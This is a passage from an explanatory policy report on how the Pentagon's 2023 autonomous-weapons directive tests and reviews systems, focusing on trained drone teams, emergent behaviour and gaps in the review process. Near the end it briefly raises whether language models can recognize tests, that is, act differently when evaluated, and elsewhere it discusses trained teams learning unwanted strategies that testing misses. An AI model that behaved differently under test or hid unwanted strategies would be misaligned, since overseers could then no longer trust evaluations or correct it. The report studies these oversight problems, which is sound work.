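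The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It exempts unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the patrol drones as they are. If their designers armed them and let them fire on human intruders, three senior officials would have to approve the system before formal development. Three officials, including two of the original three, would have to approve it again before fielding. Some operator-supervised systems that defend bases can skip this review, but only if they engage objects and not people.

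The directive requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a system will work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures. It gives no number for that confidence, but it makes a senior research official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so it does not demand proof that a team has no unwanted strategy.

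Its section on testing comes closest to the methods for describing trained teams. Tests must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", a term the glossary does not define. After a system's first operational tests, further testing must identify any new operating states that later changes introduce. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can then order more tests "to characterize the system behavior" in each new state.

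An operating state is a variable or list of variables that reflects the system's status. This definition suits software with distinct modes such as "search" and "return to base". A neural network can have a pattern like the drones' east-west shuttling without any variable that marks it, and engineers who checked only the listed states would miss it.

A characterization could plausibly satisfy the demand for an analysis of emergent behavior, because the directive prescribes no method, but it could not supply "sufficient confidence" on its own. Four hundred episodes without an unwanted strategy would not meet the requirement about adaptive adversaries if the intruders were scripted, whatever rate of unwanted behavior the episodes suggested. A stronger submission would include tests against trained intruders and under deliberately chosen conditions, and would report the number of independent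 episodes and the measured detection rate for planted faults. Officials would still have to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

The directive also provides for faults that get through testing. Before a system is fielded, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior discovered in use. For a trained team, reprogramming may mean retraining, which produces a new policy with its own untested behavior and, as with KataGo, may fix only the known fault.

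Nobody outside the government can say what evidence has been enough in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a department spokesperson's 2019 statement that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The organization also criticizes a waiver for urgent military need. As worded, the waiver keeps the testing requirements but removes the senior review, in which officials check whether the testing was adequate. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of such waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

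Whether language models can recognize tests may matter little for current weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the department is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model in one. Time and staff are more immediate concerns. In a letter to the defense secretary a week after the presidential memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if the update compressed testing. Simulated episodes would be the easiest part of testing to speed up, while field trials and human review of the results would be the hardest.

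According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would write the review process into law and add criteria for testing. It would make the office of the director of operational testing responsible for ensuring that systems work as anticipated against adaptive adversaries, in a year when the Pentagon has requested a two-thirds cut to that office's budget. The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If the repository recorded how many systems had passed their tests and later turned out to have an unwanted strategy, reviewers would have some basis for choosing a starting probability.
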